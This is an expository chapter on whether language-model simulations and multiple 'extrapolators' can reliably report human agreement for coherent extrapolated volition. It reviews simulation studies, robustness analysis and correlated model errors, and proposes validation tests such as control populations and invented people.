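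## Language models that simulate people and report too much agreement

A programmer can change the weights in a formal model of reflection and see how the level of agreement changes. A language model has no such visible settings, so nobody can look up how strongly it biases the people it simulates towards one answer. But researchers can have it simulate people whose real behaviour they know, then compare the simulated behaviour with the real behaviour.

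### Partisans who drift towards the model's leaning

Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues gave an early warning in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (2024). They had a language model write 40 Republican and 40 Democratic characters, then play them in debates about gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. A third participant, the default agent, received only the instruction "You are an American". Its answers indicated the model's political leaning when it wasn't assigned a political side. Before the debate and after each round, every agent rated how serious the problem was from 0 to 10, without seeing the others' ratings.

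The default agent's ratings hardly changed, while the partisans' ratings moved towards them. On three of the four topics the default agent was closer to the Democrats, and on those topics the Republicans moved well away from their original position. The same drift appeared when Taubenfeld and colleagues left the default agent out of the debate, so its arguments alone don't explain the drift.

They also trained the underlying model on 2,000 answers from a Republican character, 20 to each of 100 general political questions. When they reran the debates with the original character descriptions, the agents, including the Democrats, moved towards the Republican position. Training on Democratic answers had the opposite effect. Since the descriptions had not changed, the shift must have come from the model.

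Pairs of simulated Republicans also became more moderate when they talked to each other. Real people often become more polarized instead, as groups of like-minded Labour or Conservative supporters in England did in a study by Sara Hobolt and colleagues. This part of the 2024 result has not held up as well. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues, 2025) used newer models, more specific debate questions and a separate model to score attitudes. Its Republican agents again drifted towards the Democrats, but on some topics agents from the same party strengthened one another's views.

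Neither study matched its agents to real people, so we can't tell from these studies how far a real Republican would have moved in the same debate.

### Simulated changes of mind

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for a single step, in which someone reads a few comments and may change their mind. They asked 391 people in the UK for their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs, using a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". For each topic, the participants then read three Reddit comments, gave their view again, and ranked the comments by how convincing they were.

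Six language models then simulated every participant. Each model received the comments the participant had read, the participant's starting view and familiarity with the topic, some demographic details, and the results of a short personality test.

For five of the six models, the simulated final views showed no significant overall bias, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The individual errors were larger, averaging between 0.64 and 0.90 points on a scale whose ends are four points apart.

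Most models also put too many people at the neutral point and too few at the extremes. Real participants often kept their original view, while simulated participants changed theirs more often but tended to move less when they did.

The models were also poor at predicting what would persuade people. Their rankings of the comments had almost no correlation with the rankings given by the people they were simulating. The simulated participants agreed with one another about which comments were convincing much more than the real participants did.

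This could matter a great deal for extrapolation, which has to predict how a person would respond to arguments they haven't heard. If an extrapolator assumes that the same arguments convince everyone, it will predict that people who start far apart move in the same direction. Pohl and colleagues didn't test whether the comments a model ranked highest were the ones that changed its simulated views, so this is only a possibility.

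The wording of the question also affected some models more than people. Half of the participants saw the statement that everyone should receive a basic income, and the other half saw its opposite. After real participants read the comments, their support for a basic income fell by 0.43 points with the first wording and 0.36 with the second. In Gemini 3 Flash's simulations, it fell by 0.54 and 0.05. An extrapolator with this fault could reach different conclusions about the same people depending on phrasing that hardly affects them.

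The better results depended on giving the models each person's real starting view. When the models instead inferred it from demographic details, personality results and familiarity with the topic, all six produced the wrong distribution of starting views, and their final views then differed significantly from the human ones. Removing the demographic and personality details while keeping the real starting views made no consistent difference.

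Pohl and colleagues warn of "simulation drift". Only the first round of a simulation can start from people's real views, and every later round starts from views the model produced, so errors may build up. They infer this from their single-step results and did not run a longer simulation. If they are right, the problem would be much worse for an extrapolator that simulated decades of reflection.

### Less variety than in real samples

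The shortage of extreme views resembles the clustering of simulated personalities described earlier. In *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) write that language models act like an "average persona" because training rewards them for predicting likely text, which favours common responses over rare ones. In a game where players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess, GPT-4 reproduced the most popular human answers but chose the less popular ones far less often than people do.

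Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 simulation studies from 2023 to 2025, chosen from leading conferences and highly cited work. Fourteen compared their results with outside evidence about people, and all fourteen checked the average. Only nine checked the variety of responses, and seven of those found less variety than among humans.

The amount of flattening depends on the model. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) compared three models with 522 people who rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. People rated headlines that favoured their own side about half a point higher than headlines that favoured the other side. GPT-5.2 reproduced 86% of this gap, and Gemma 2, a much smaller model, reproduced 36%. The smallest model, a version of Llama 3.2, showed no gap. A strong model may preserve differences that a weak one loses, but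 this comparison does not cover differences within each political side.

### Replaying a hundred human discussions

Shao (2026), *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, gives the most direct evidence on how often a simulated group ends in agreement when the real group did not, which none of the results above measures. The human groups had discussed the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle about four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. If the cards show E, K, 4 and 7, the players must decide which to turn over to check the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on the other side. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule, but people often choose E and 4.

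In a public collection of 500 such discussions, participants answered the puzzle alone, discussed it by text chat, and then answered again. Shao used 400 of the groups to adjust the simulation and the other 100 to test it. Shao had registered the test's main analysis in advance.

For each person in these 100 groups, Shao created an agent that started from that person's first answer. The agents received neither the solution nor any of the human conversation, and could learn one another's answers only through the simulated discussion. In the main version, Shao instructed the agents to reason from their assigned answer and defend it, and reminded them of that answer at every turn. Without these starting answers, the agents would have agreed simply by being right, because language models solve the puzzle far more often than people do, and the comparison would have meant little.

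All the agents in the main study used DeepSeek's deepseek-v4-flash, in either chat mode or reasoning mode. Shao counted a group as in full agreement if every member finished with the same set of cards, whether or not that set was correct.

By the simplest count, 24.0% of the human groups reached full agreement, compared with 86.0% of the simulated groups in chat mode and 96.0% in reasoning mode. This comparison is unfair to the humans because the collection records each person's last known choice, and about a fifth of the participants never posted a message. If three people discuss the puzzle and settle on E and 7, while a fourth who chose E and 4 beforehand says nothing, the group counts as divided, although nobody knows what the fourth person thought by the end. The simulation required a final answer from every agent, and only 0.2% of agents stayed silent throughout.

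Shao therefore recalculated the human figure in several ways. When Shao counted only people who had posted at least one message, 57.0% of groups agreed. When Shao counted only submitted answers, 52.0% of the 98 groups with at least two submissions agreed.

Human and agent participation match most closely in the 45 groups in which every human spoke. Of these groups, 51.1% reached full agreement. When agents replayed the same groups, 85.2% agreed in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode. The gaps are 34.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 19.3 to 48.9) and 44.4 points (29.6 to 59.3). Comparing submitted answers gives almost identical gaps of 34.0 and 43.9 points. The simplest count had made each gap about 28 points too large.

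Shao chose these fairer comparisons after seeing the results. The 45 groups are also smaller than average, which might affect people and agents differently. But only one of the groups began unanimous, so they were not already close to agreement. Two different ways of correcting the count also gave nearly the same answer.

The agreement did not depend on when the simulation stopped. In the main version, a discussion ended once the agents had agreed for two rounds, so it might have missed later disagreement. When Shao let every discussion run to a fixed length, 87.0% of groups agreed in chat mode and 100.0% in reasoning mode.

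Telling agents to defend their answers reduced agreement somewhat, from 98.7% of groups to 81.7% in chat mode and from 100% to 96.0% in reasoning mode. Repeating the assigned answer at every turn brought no further improvement. Even with these reminders, only 34.6% of agents in chat mode and 17.1% in reasoning mode kept their answer throughout the discussion.

A second model, Qwen3-14B, produced full agreement in 65.7% of the groups. That is far above the raw human figure but only about 14 points above the figure based on submitted answers, so the size of the error may vary a lot between models.

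*From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026) compared the same collection of human discussions with groups of agents based on four models. The agents gave their own first answers rather than representing particular people. They followed the majority more than humans did and settled on an answer sooner. When only one member had initially chosen a particular card, human groups almost always mentioned it, but the agents often didn't.

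Yet the agents were no worse than people at preserving a correct minority view. In groups of three that began with three different answers, only one of them right, the final average score fell below the best member's starting score in 51% of the simulated groups and 79% of the human ones. There were only 56 such human groups, but the comparison suggests that agents can conform more than people do without losing the right answer more often.

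### Agreement without contact

Shao's agents might have agreed because they influenced one another, or because each would have reached the same answer alone. To separate these explanations, Shao reran the discussions at a fixed length and hid each agent's messages from the others. The table shows the share of all groups that reached full agreement, with the shares that agreed on right and wrong answers in brackets. It also includes results for a reworded version of the puzzle.

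| Version | Chat mode | Reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|
| Original puzzle, messages visible | 87.0% (55.0% right, 32.0% wrong) | 100.0% (88.3% right, 11.7% wrong) |
| Original puzzle, messages hidden | 31.0% (26.3% right, 4.7% wrong) | 91.0% (all right) |
| Reworded puzzle, messages visible | 80.0% (36.7% right, 43.3% wrong) | 98.7% (24.7% right, 74.0% wrong) |

In chat mode, most of the agreement, including nearly all the agreement on wrong answers, depended on the agents seeing one another's messages. In reasoning mode, hiding the messages made little difference. Only one of the 100 groups began with all its agents giving the same answer, yet 91.0% ended that way even though the agents learned nothing about one another's views.

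The agents may have reached the 91.0% agreement simply by solving the puzzle, since it is well known and they agreed only on the correct answer. If four people work separately and each has a 97.7% chance of being right, all four will be right about 91% of the time. Their agreement would then come from shared competence, like the schoolchildren's agreement on a sum.

It would still be a badly wrong simulation of the participants. About 11% of the real participants started with the correct answer and 33% finished with it. In the main version of the simulation, the share of reasoning agents with the correct answer rose from 11% to 85%.

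Shao reworded the puzzle to remove the familiar answer, replacing the letters and numbers with the words "maple", "birch", "lantern" and "candle" but keeping the same logical structure. In reasoning mode, the agents still agreed in 98.7% of groups, almost as often as before. But they lost most of their accuracy, and 74.0% of all groups now agreed on a wrong answer.

These figures describe agreement within each group, so different groups may have settled on different wrong answers. They are still a serious problem for anyone who treats agreement among careful reasoners as evidence that they are right. Near-unanimity went with a high rate of correct answers on the original puzzle and a high rate of errors on the reworded one, so someone who saw only the level of agreement couldn't have known whether the answers were mostly right or mostly wrong.

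It remains unclear why the agents agreed on the wrong answer, because Shao did not repeat the hidden-message control on the reworded puzzle. Since the agents shared a model, each might have made the same mistake alone, or one might have made it and persuaded the rest. If agreement stayed high with the messages hidden, independent mistakes would be the more likely explanation, and if it fell sharply, persuasion would be.

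The rewording may also have drawn the agents towards particular cards, either because the new words have everyday associations or because the rule sounds less natural. Shao also replayed most groups only once in this version, compared with three times in the main study.

The study tested one main model on one logic puzzle. The results from chat and reasoning modes are not independent because both are settings of that model, and the check with Qwen reused the same 100 human groups.

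### A classroom discussion with the opposite result

Shao also tried the method on a question with no agreed right answer, and the agents' opinions converged less than people's did. Twenty people in five classroom groups had discussed, in Japanese, the ethics of using AI in hiring. The eight who had looked for a job began with different opinions from the twelve who had not.

Shao measured the gap between their average opinions across five rating questions. Among the real participants, the gap fell from 2.59 before they read about the topic to 0.60 after the discussion. In two of the three versions of the simulation, the gap was still about 1.91 at the end, and the agents had closed it only about a third as much as the people had. In the third version, which reminded agents of their assigned opinions at every turn, they closed it 64% as much. This is odd, since such reminders might be expected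 to keep opinions apart.

This is a different measure from full agreement, so the results can't be compared directly with those from the card puzzle. Because there were only 20 people and one run of each version, Shao treats the results as a description of this class alone. Shao also used a locally run model to process the participants' text, so the task may not be the only difference from the main study.

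One possible explanation is that agents converge when a problem has a definite answer and keep their assigned opinions when it doesn't. But the agents in the 2024 partisan debates converged on political questions, which is evidence against this as a general rule. The instructions, the model and the way researchers measure agreement may also matter.

### From predicting discussions to extrapolating values

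These experiments were attempts to predict what people would say after reading a few comments or taking part in a short discussion. None of them extrapolated anybody's values, and a correct extrapolation can be a bad prediction of what a person would say in those conditions.

In the card puzzle, a good prediction of a human group has to include its mistakes and its silent and stubborn members, while a good extrapolation should correct the mistakes, as it does for Fred and the diamond. The players presumably all wanted to solve the puzzle, so they would all have chosen the correct cards if they had reasoned better. In the main study, 84.0% of the simulated groups in reasoning mode agreed on the right answer. That is far more often than the real groups did, but it may be close to how they would have answered with better reasoning. A higher rate of agreement than in the human groups is therefore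 not enough to show that the agreement is spurious.

That defence fails for the reworded puzzle, because better reasoning would not lead the players to the wrong cards. We know this only because the puzzle has a correct answer. If an extrapolator reported 98.7% agreement on how to divide wealth between generations, we would have no known correct answer to check it against, so we could not tell whether the agreement reflected insight or a shared mistake.

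The finding that a language model may not stay faithful to the person it is simulating does carry over to extrapolation. Most of Shao's agents abandoned the answers they had been instructed to defend, and Taubenfeld and colleagues could shift their simulated partisans' views by retraining the model while leaving the characters' descriptions unchanged. In both cases the model's tendencies partly overrode the information about the person, much as a heavily weighted default does in the earlier formula. An extrapolator can't solve this by holding everyone to their present views, because it has to let people change their minds. It has to predict which changes each person would make, and these experiments give little reason to trust a language model to do that.

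The results on starting views also apply to extrapolation. Pohl and colleagues found that a person's age, job and personality were poor substitutes for asking what the person thought. An extrapolator for all of humanity would have direct evidence of some people's views and would have to guess the views of many others. If it guessed as these models did, it would make those others look more moderate than they are, even before it imagined how they might change their minds on reflection.

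Designers can't fix these errors with a standard correction, such as subtracting 34 points from the agreement a model reports. That correction would have made the classroom simulation worse, and even on the card puzzle the error varied between models and modes. To choose the right correction, designers would need human results for the same kind of question. No such results exist for fifty years of reflection, and a second language model with similar faults would be a poor substitute.

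## Why agreement among several extrapolators may count for little

If nobody can fully trust one extrapolator, an obvious remedy is to run several and let an AI act only on agreement that appears in all their results. Different teams could build them using different methods, so a default in one would not necessarily appear in the others.

Using several extrapolators works well if they make different mistakes. Suppose each has a 5% chance of reporting agreement on a proposal that really divides people. If their errors are independent, the chance that two extrapolators both make this mistake is 0.05², or 0.25%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, where 0 means independent and 1 means they always err together, the chance is 3.1%, so the second extrapolator removes less than half of the original 5% risk.

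### When agreement among false models is evidence

Population biologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did. Their models simplify nature, so any result might come from the simplifications. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) proposed treating one problem with several models that simplify it differently. If they all lead to similar results, he wrote, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Philosophers call this method robustness analysis.

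Levins's main example was the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to cope with a wide range of conditions. Two of his models supported it, one with two distinct environments and the other with a continuous range. But in both he ignored genetics and assumed that populations evolve towards whatever is best for them. He therefore built a third model, with one gene in two versions, and it supported the claim too. Another model that ignored genetics would have added much less support.

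Levins also gave an example of misleading agreement. The standard equation for population growth implies that fast-breeding species have smaller average populations, and so does a very different model with many predators and prey. He traced both results to an unintended side effect of a high growth rate, which also makes an oversized population crash faster. The result can reverse if predators remove a fixed proportion p of the population. A population with growth rate r and upper limit K then settles at K(1 − p/r). If K is 1,000 and p is 0.1, that gives 500 animals when r is 0.2 and 800 when r is 0.5.

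Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, attacked the method. Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, reconstructs their argument as three cases: a modeller may know that at least one of the models is true, know that all are false, or not know either way. In the first case, anything that all the models imply must be true. In the other two, they argued, the agreement is no evidence. Designers of extrapolators would face the same difficulty, since they could not know that even one of ten extrapolators was correct. Bycroft (2010), in *Going Outside the Model*, thinks Orzack and Sober's real concern was how anyone could ensure that the models are independent.

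Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, argues that agreement among models with false assumptions differs from agreement among measuring instruments, because the truth of a conclusion doesn't cause such models to reach it. Calling the models' agreement no evidence at all may still seem too strict, because we often trust agreement among imperfect sources. Harris imagines weighing herself on several bathroom scales from different manufacturers, all of which show 300 pounds. Any of them might be faulty, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if they were all wrong by the same amount. This reasoning assumes that the scales share no fault, and it relies on her weight causing the readings, which explains why working scales agree.

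Extrapolators built from language models would fall somewhere in between. What people think now affects the models through what they write. But nobody has yet formed the wishes they would have after fifty years of reflection, so those wishes can't have influenced any training data. An extrapolator has to infer them using assumptions about how people change.

Weisberg defends a more modest use of robustness, with an example about pesticides. In the simplest model of predators and prey, the ratio of average predator numbers to average prey numbers is rb/m, where r is the growth rate of the prey, b is the rate at which predators turn captured prey into offspring, and m is the death rate of the predators. A pesticide that harms both species lowers r and raises m, so the ratio falls and the prey become relatively more common. The result still holds when modellers limit the number of prey or how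 much each predator can eat.

Weisberg concludes that, other things being equal, a general pesticide will favour the prey in an ecosystem with the structure these models share. Biologists still have to observe whether a particular ecosystem has that structure. Agreement among extrapolators would support a similar conditional claim, that people would agree if they changed in the ways all the extrapolators assume. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* adds that varying one assumption shows only that the result doesn't depend on that assumption. The result may still depend on a false one that every model shares.

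### Relatedness among climate models

Climate scientists routinely combine forecasts from many models, so they have had to ask how independent those models are. In *Climate model genealogy*, Masson and Knutti (2011) grouped models by how similarly surface temperature and rainfall varied across space and time in their control simulations. Models from the same institution were similar, as were successive versions of one model and models that used versions of the same atmospheric component.

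*Climate model genealogy: Generation CMIP5 and how we got there*, a follow-up on a newer generation of models, reports that they matched observations better than their predecessors and that the poorest models had disappeared. Most were still strongly tied to their predecessors, and some teams had exchanged ideas and code. Teams sensibly copy what works, which can both improve the models and make them less independent. If every team adopts the same good component, they all inherit its remaining errors.

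In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), the philosopher Wendy Parker examined what scientists may conclude when all the current models support the same hypothesis about future climate. She considered whether the agreement shows that the hypothesis is likely to be true, justifies significantly more confidence in it, or makes the claim to have evidence for it more secure. She found that none of these followed from the arguments she considered, though she thought the prospects were better in some other fields. Scientists can still have evidence for the hypothesis besides the models' agreement.

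Corey Dethier accepts most of this but defends an exception. He thinks agreement is generally unreliable when competing hypotheses could both be true, as with overlapping ranges, and more informative when they exclude each other. Suppose all models predict warming of 2 to 4 degrees. Their agreement hardly helps us choose between that range and one of 3 to 5 degrees, because 3.5 degrees would fit both. A vague report that everyone wants "flourishing" has the same weakness.

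Even when the hypotheses exclude each other, counting related models separately can distort the result. *A Representative Democracy to reduce interdependency in a multi-model ensemble* (Sanderson, Knutti and Caldwell) proposed a way to make the models less interdependent. More recently, Kuma and colleagues traced the code ancestry of 167 models and sorted them into 12 main families. Eos, a science magazine, explains that giving all models equal weight can over-represent some code and bias the result. Kuma and colleagues therefore proposed weighting by family or by shared code.

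Suppose six related models each predict a change of 4 units, while four unrelated models each predict 1. The simple average is 2.8. If each family of models gets equal weight, the six related models count as one and the average is 1.6. This weighting prevents the largest family from dominating, but it can't remove an error that all the families share.

### The effective number of models

A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much correlated errors reduce the value of having many models. Suppose n models have errors of the same size on average, and r is the average correlation between the errors of two models. The effective number of independent models is

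n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If each model's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation r, the average of all n errors has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of k independent errors would have variance σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives the formula k = n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

Ten models with r = 0.6 are worth 10/6.4, or about 1.6 independent ones. As the number of models grows, the effective number approaches 1/r and can't exceed it.

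| Average correlation of errors | 3 models | 10 models | 100 models | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

At a correlation of 0.6, increasing the number of models from ten to a hundred adds almost no evidence. Three models with a correlation of 0.1 would provide more evidence than the hundred.

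The formula can still overstate the value of agreement, because an ordinary correlation measures only how errors vary around their average. If ten extrapolators each overstate support for every proposal by 2 points and otherwise err independently, r is 0 and the formula gives ten independent models, but averaging their estimates leaves all of the 2-point bias.

### Shared errors across language models

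In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models from different companies make independent errors. They used two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions, one covering 71 models and the other 349, and measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

When two models in the smaller collection both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. In the larger collection, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models agreed more if they came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for these relationships. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer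 on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

These percentages are not values of r, so putting 0.6 from the smaller collection into the formula would be a mistake. Some wrong answers are also more tempting than others, so people might choose the same ones. That would explain part of the agreement without making it more trustworthy.

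In a separate test, Kim and colleagues did estimate a correlation of errors. Twenty models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions. The researchers rated 450 of the pairs by hand and treated the difference between a model's rating and theirs as the model's error. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65. With that value of r, all twenty models would be worth about 1.5 independent ones.

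The true figure could be lower, because the human ratings contain errors too. If a person rates a good résumé too harshly, every model that rated it correctly appears to have made the same error. If the models' errors were independent and the human errors were as large as the models', the measured correlation would still be 0.5. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these ratings are subjective. Questions about extrapolated values would be even harder to rate.

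Kim and colleagues also had models judge one another's answers to the multiple-choice questions. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it had made the same mistake. An extrapolator that checked another could approve spurious coherence for the same reason.

### Similar answers to open questions

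Questions about values are more like open-ended requests than multiple-choice tests. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They measured similarity with embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 is the maximum. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a social media page about success.

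Jiang and colleagues mention that answers to randomly chosen requests have a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2, but caution that this is not a matched baseline. Two descriptions of a phone case will resemble each other more than either resembles a poem, even if the descriptions contain different ideas.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, tried to measure that effect by comparing pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. They found that 20% to 32% of these pairs still had a similarity above 0.8, the main threshold in the earlier paper. Ordinary pairs of answers to the same request passed the threshold two to three times as often, so the shared request doesn't explain all of the similarity.

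Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 models for metaphors about time. Of the 750 answers, 80.5% compared time to a river, but time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. Changing the prompt reliably increased variety. They conclude that the published evidence doesn't establish a hivemind, but they don't claim to have ruled one out.

Neither paper compares the models with people answering the same requests. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett that made this comparison on creative tasks and found that models' answers resembled one another much more than people's did.

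Similarity between texts is a poor substitute for a correlation of errors, though. No metaphor about time is correct, so the models that chose a river weren't wrong. Similar texts can also reach opposite conclusions, as when two essays discuss the same arguments about inheritance tax and only one supports it. These results are a reason to doubt that models from different companies are independent, but they don't provide the error correlation that the formula needs.

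### Simulated security experts who disagree

A study of computer security experts seems to support the opposite view. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) surveyed six people who work in security operations centres, which monitor an organisation's systems for attacks. The survey asked how they used AI, which tasks they had automated and what held them back. Six language models then answered as each expert ten times, using a description of the person's job and background.

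The models' answers agreed little with one another and no better with the experts' answers. Even a single model gave only partly consistent answers when it simulated the same person again. The exact level of agreement is hard to determine because the paper describes its similarity scale as running both from 0 to 1 and from −1 to 1.

The task partly explains the difference from the other studies. A description of an analyst's job and employer doesn't reveal which tasks her team has automated, so the models had to guess, whereas a multiple-choice question often has one especially tempting wrong answer, and a request for a metaphor elicits a few familiar images. Two of the six models were also small, and some were already old. That may have reduced agreement, since the results of Kim and colleagues suggest that weaker models share fewer errors.

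The level of agreement also depends on how it is measured. Suppose one model ticks detection, investigation and response in a list of eight capabilities, and another ticks investigation, response and reporting. Their answers don't match exactly, but they share two of the four capabilities that either one ticked, which gives a similarity of 0.5. They also treat six of the eight options the same way, which gives 0.75. Giarimpampa and colleagues used both partial measures for such questions, but required exact matches on questions with a single answer.

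The results were different for groups than for individuals. In a second exercise, the models had to reproduce the overall pattern of answers in a survey of 20 practitioners. The models produced broadly similar patterns, and a model that repeated the task produced almost the same pattern again. But most of these patterns fitted the human one poorly by a measure that heavily penalizes errors about rare answers. In a third exercise, which covered surveys from 2017 to 2025, the models' answers didn't follow the changes in the real answers.

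Two models can make different predictions about every individual and still make the same prediction about the group. If one model predicts that only experts 1, 2 and 3 in a group of six favour a tool, and another predicts that only experts 4, 5 and 6 do, their predictions differ for all six people, but both predict that half the group is in favour.

Models' errors can therefore be much more correlated when they predict group averages than when they predict individual answers. Suppose two models share an error on each question that is the same for every person and has a variance of 1. Each model also makes an independent error about each person, with a variance of 9. For individual answers, r is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. When each model averages its answers over 100 people, the variance of the independent errors falls to 0.09 and r rises to 1/1.09, or about 0.92. By the formula, ten such models are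 equivalent to 5.3 independent models when they predict individual answers, but to only 1.1 when they predict the average.

Coherent extrapolated volition depends on what large groups of people would want, so the higher correlation, the one for groups, is probably the relevant one. If extrapolators agreed little about particular people, that would be weak evidence that they reached a unanimous report about humanity independently.

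### Estimating the correlation without correct answers

All these calculations need a value for r, and researchers can measure it only if they know what the errors are. Kim and colleagues could identify errors by comparing each answer with an answer key or a human rating, but nobody has an answer key for what people would want after long reflection.

Agreement between extrapolators doesn't show whether their errors are independent. Suppose two extrapolators estimate average support for a hundred proposals, with errors unrelated to the correct values, and their estimates have a correlation of 0.8. The correct values could have a variance of 4 and the errors could be independent, with a variance of 1. But the correct values could also have a variance of 1, and the errors a variance of 4 and a correlation of 0.75. The average of ten such extrapolators would be as accurate as the average of ten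 with independent errors in the first case, but only about 1.3 in the second.

If every extrapolator relies more on the same default as it goes further, r will rise with distance. Designers who measure r on questions that people can answer today, and assume that it stays the same for extrapolated wishes, would then treat the extrapolators' agreement as stronger evidence than it is.

Like the climate scientists, they could also trace what the extrapolators have in common, such as training data, developers and methods. This can identify extrapolators that are obviously related, but companies often keep such details private, as the unexplained match between the Google and Writer models illustrates. Shared ideas are even harder to trace. Ten teams could write entirely separate code and all assume that a wiser person's desires form a unified system. Their extrapolators might then agree because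 of that assumption, and comparing their code would not reveal it.

Without a good estimate of r, it is most honest to try a range of values. If r could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, ten extrapolators are equivalent to between 5.3 and 1.1 independent ones, so their agreement might add a good deal of evidence or almost none.

Disagreement is easier to interpret than agreement, at least if each question has one correct answer. When two extrapolators contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, however closely related they are. So an AI that treated any contradiction as a reason to wait would gain some protection from a second extrapolator, even if it couldn't tell how much their agreement was worth.

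But there may not be one correct answer. If a person's reflection could reach several end points, as Yudkowsky allows, two extrapolators that return different end points might both be right. Nobody could then calculate their errors, or how those errors correlate, without first deciding which end points count as correct.

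## Tests that separate shared values from effects of the procedure

Although nobody can check a long extrapolation directly, designers can change the people, the extrapolator or its settings in known ways and see whether the output changes as it should. They can also compare short extrapolations with real people.

The five tests below come from statistics and from the checking of computer simulations. A few short web searches found nobody who has proposed them for CEV, though someone may have. Yudkowsky states the principle behind them, which is to trust nothing "until you see that it works better than you do". He warns that parts that work separately may fail together, but leaves the method of checking to a future theory.

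Arbital comes closer with the example of a person who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. An AI could work out what this person would ask for if they learned that their preferences were circular. If the answer varied wildly with the wording of the explanation, Arbital suggests doing something simpler, such as letting the person pick the topping. This tests the robustness of one person's extrapolation, but CEV also needs checks on agreement between people.

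### Control populations

To run this test, designers pick a disputed question and several groups whose values on it are known to differ. They write down how the results should differ, then run the same extrapolator on every group.

In the earlier four-person example, the extrapolator gave a weight of 0.8 to a default of 5. The table shows what happens when everyone's correct position moves down.

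| Group | Correct positions | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −6, −2, 2, 6 | 2.8, 3.6, 4.4, 5.2 |
| Everyone down by 4 | −10, −6, −2, 2 | 2, 2.8, 3.6, 4.4 |
| Everyone down by 8 | −14, −10, −6, −2 | 1.2, 2, 2.8, 3.6 |

Three of the four people in the second group oppose the proposal, and all four in the third group do, but the extrapolator reports unanimous support each time. The test also measures the size of the fault. The average output falls by only 0.8 when the correct average falls by 4, so the people have a weight of one fifth in the output and the default has four fifths.

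The choice of control matters. If the designers had reversed everyone's position, Ana would have moved to 6 and Dev to −6, but the group's mix of views would have stayed the same, so even a perfect extrapolator would have reported the same overall result.

An extrapolator passes if its results change with the people in roughly the expected way. Passing rules out a default that largely determines the results, but the individual results could still be wrong. An extrapolator could also fail only because it corrected the mistakes that made people disagree. To make this less likely, designers should choose people who accept the same facts, have argued with one another for years, and still disagree.

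Control populations also ease a problem with inspecting CEV's output. In an example from Arbital, ancient Greeks build CEV, look at the result, and are horrified that it contains no glorious deaths in battle. Seeing the result might tempt them to override it, but without looking they could miss a fault that turns their world into paperclips. Testing the extrapolator on other populations could reveal some faults before anyone saw the result for Greece.

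### Invented people with known values

Designers can also invent people, decide in advance what a correct extrapolation of each would be, and see whether the extrapolator finds it. A useful set would include several kinds of people:

- Someone like Fred, who asks for the wrong box only because he is mistaken about the diamond. His choice should change.
- Someone like the coherent Caligula, who already knows what his victims feel and has no wish to become kinder. His cruelty should remain.
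- Someone whose final view depends on which of two books she reads first. The extrapolator should report both outcomes.

Without this variety, a bad extrapolator could pass. One that returned everyone's present wishes would get Caligula right and Fred wrong, while one that made everybody kind and well informed would do the opposite.

In the numerical example, two invented people are enough to identify the default. If their correct positions are −10 and 10, the extrapolator returns 2 and 6. The difference shrinks from 20 to 4, so the default has a weight of 0.8. The default is 5, the only position the extrapolator would return unchanged. A real extrapolator would be less regular, and designers would need to test it with many invented people on many questions.

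Programmers use a similar check in health simulations. Vivarium's *Automated verification and validation (V&V)* explains that if they put a known disease rate into a simulation, they can verify that the simulated population falls ill at that rate. The simulated rate should get arbitrarily close to the known one as the population grows. In validation, by contrast, programmers specify a range where they expect the result to fall. Recovering planted values is verification in this sense. It shows that the extrapolator can preserve values it is given, but not that it can work out the values of real people.

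*Preserving Disagreement* (2026) describes a related check on simulated policy evaluators, each assigned a set of values. A language model scores whether each evaluator's reasoning fits those values. The scores were consistent when repeated and correlated strongly with a second model's scores, although related models can share errors.

The paper also notes that high scores may partly reflect vocabulary. An evaluator who cares about security can easily sound consistent when supporting a programme to keep families together, because words like "stability" suit both the value and the policy. The same evaluator would have to work harder to defend deregulation. The evaluators were also less varied than their role names suggested, since three shared the security perspective.

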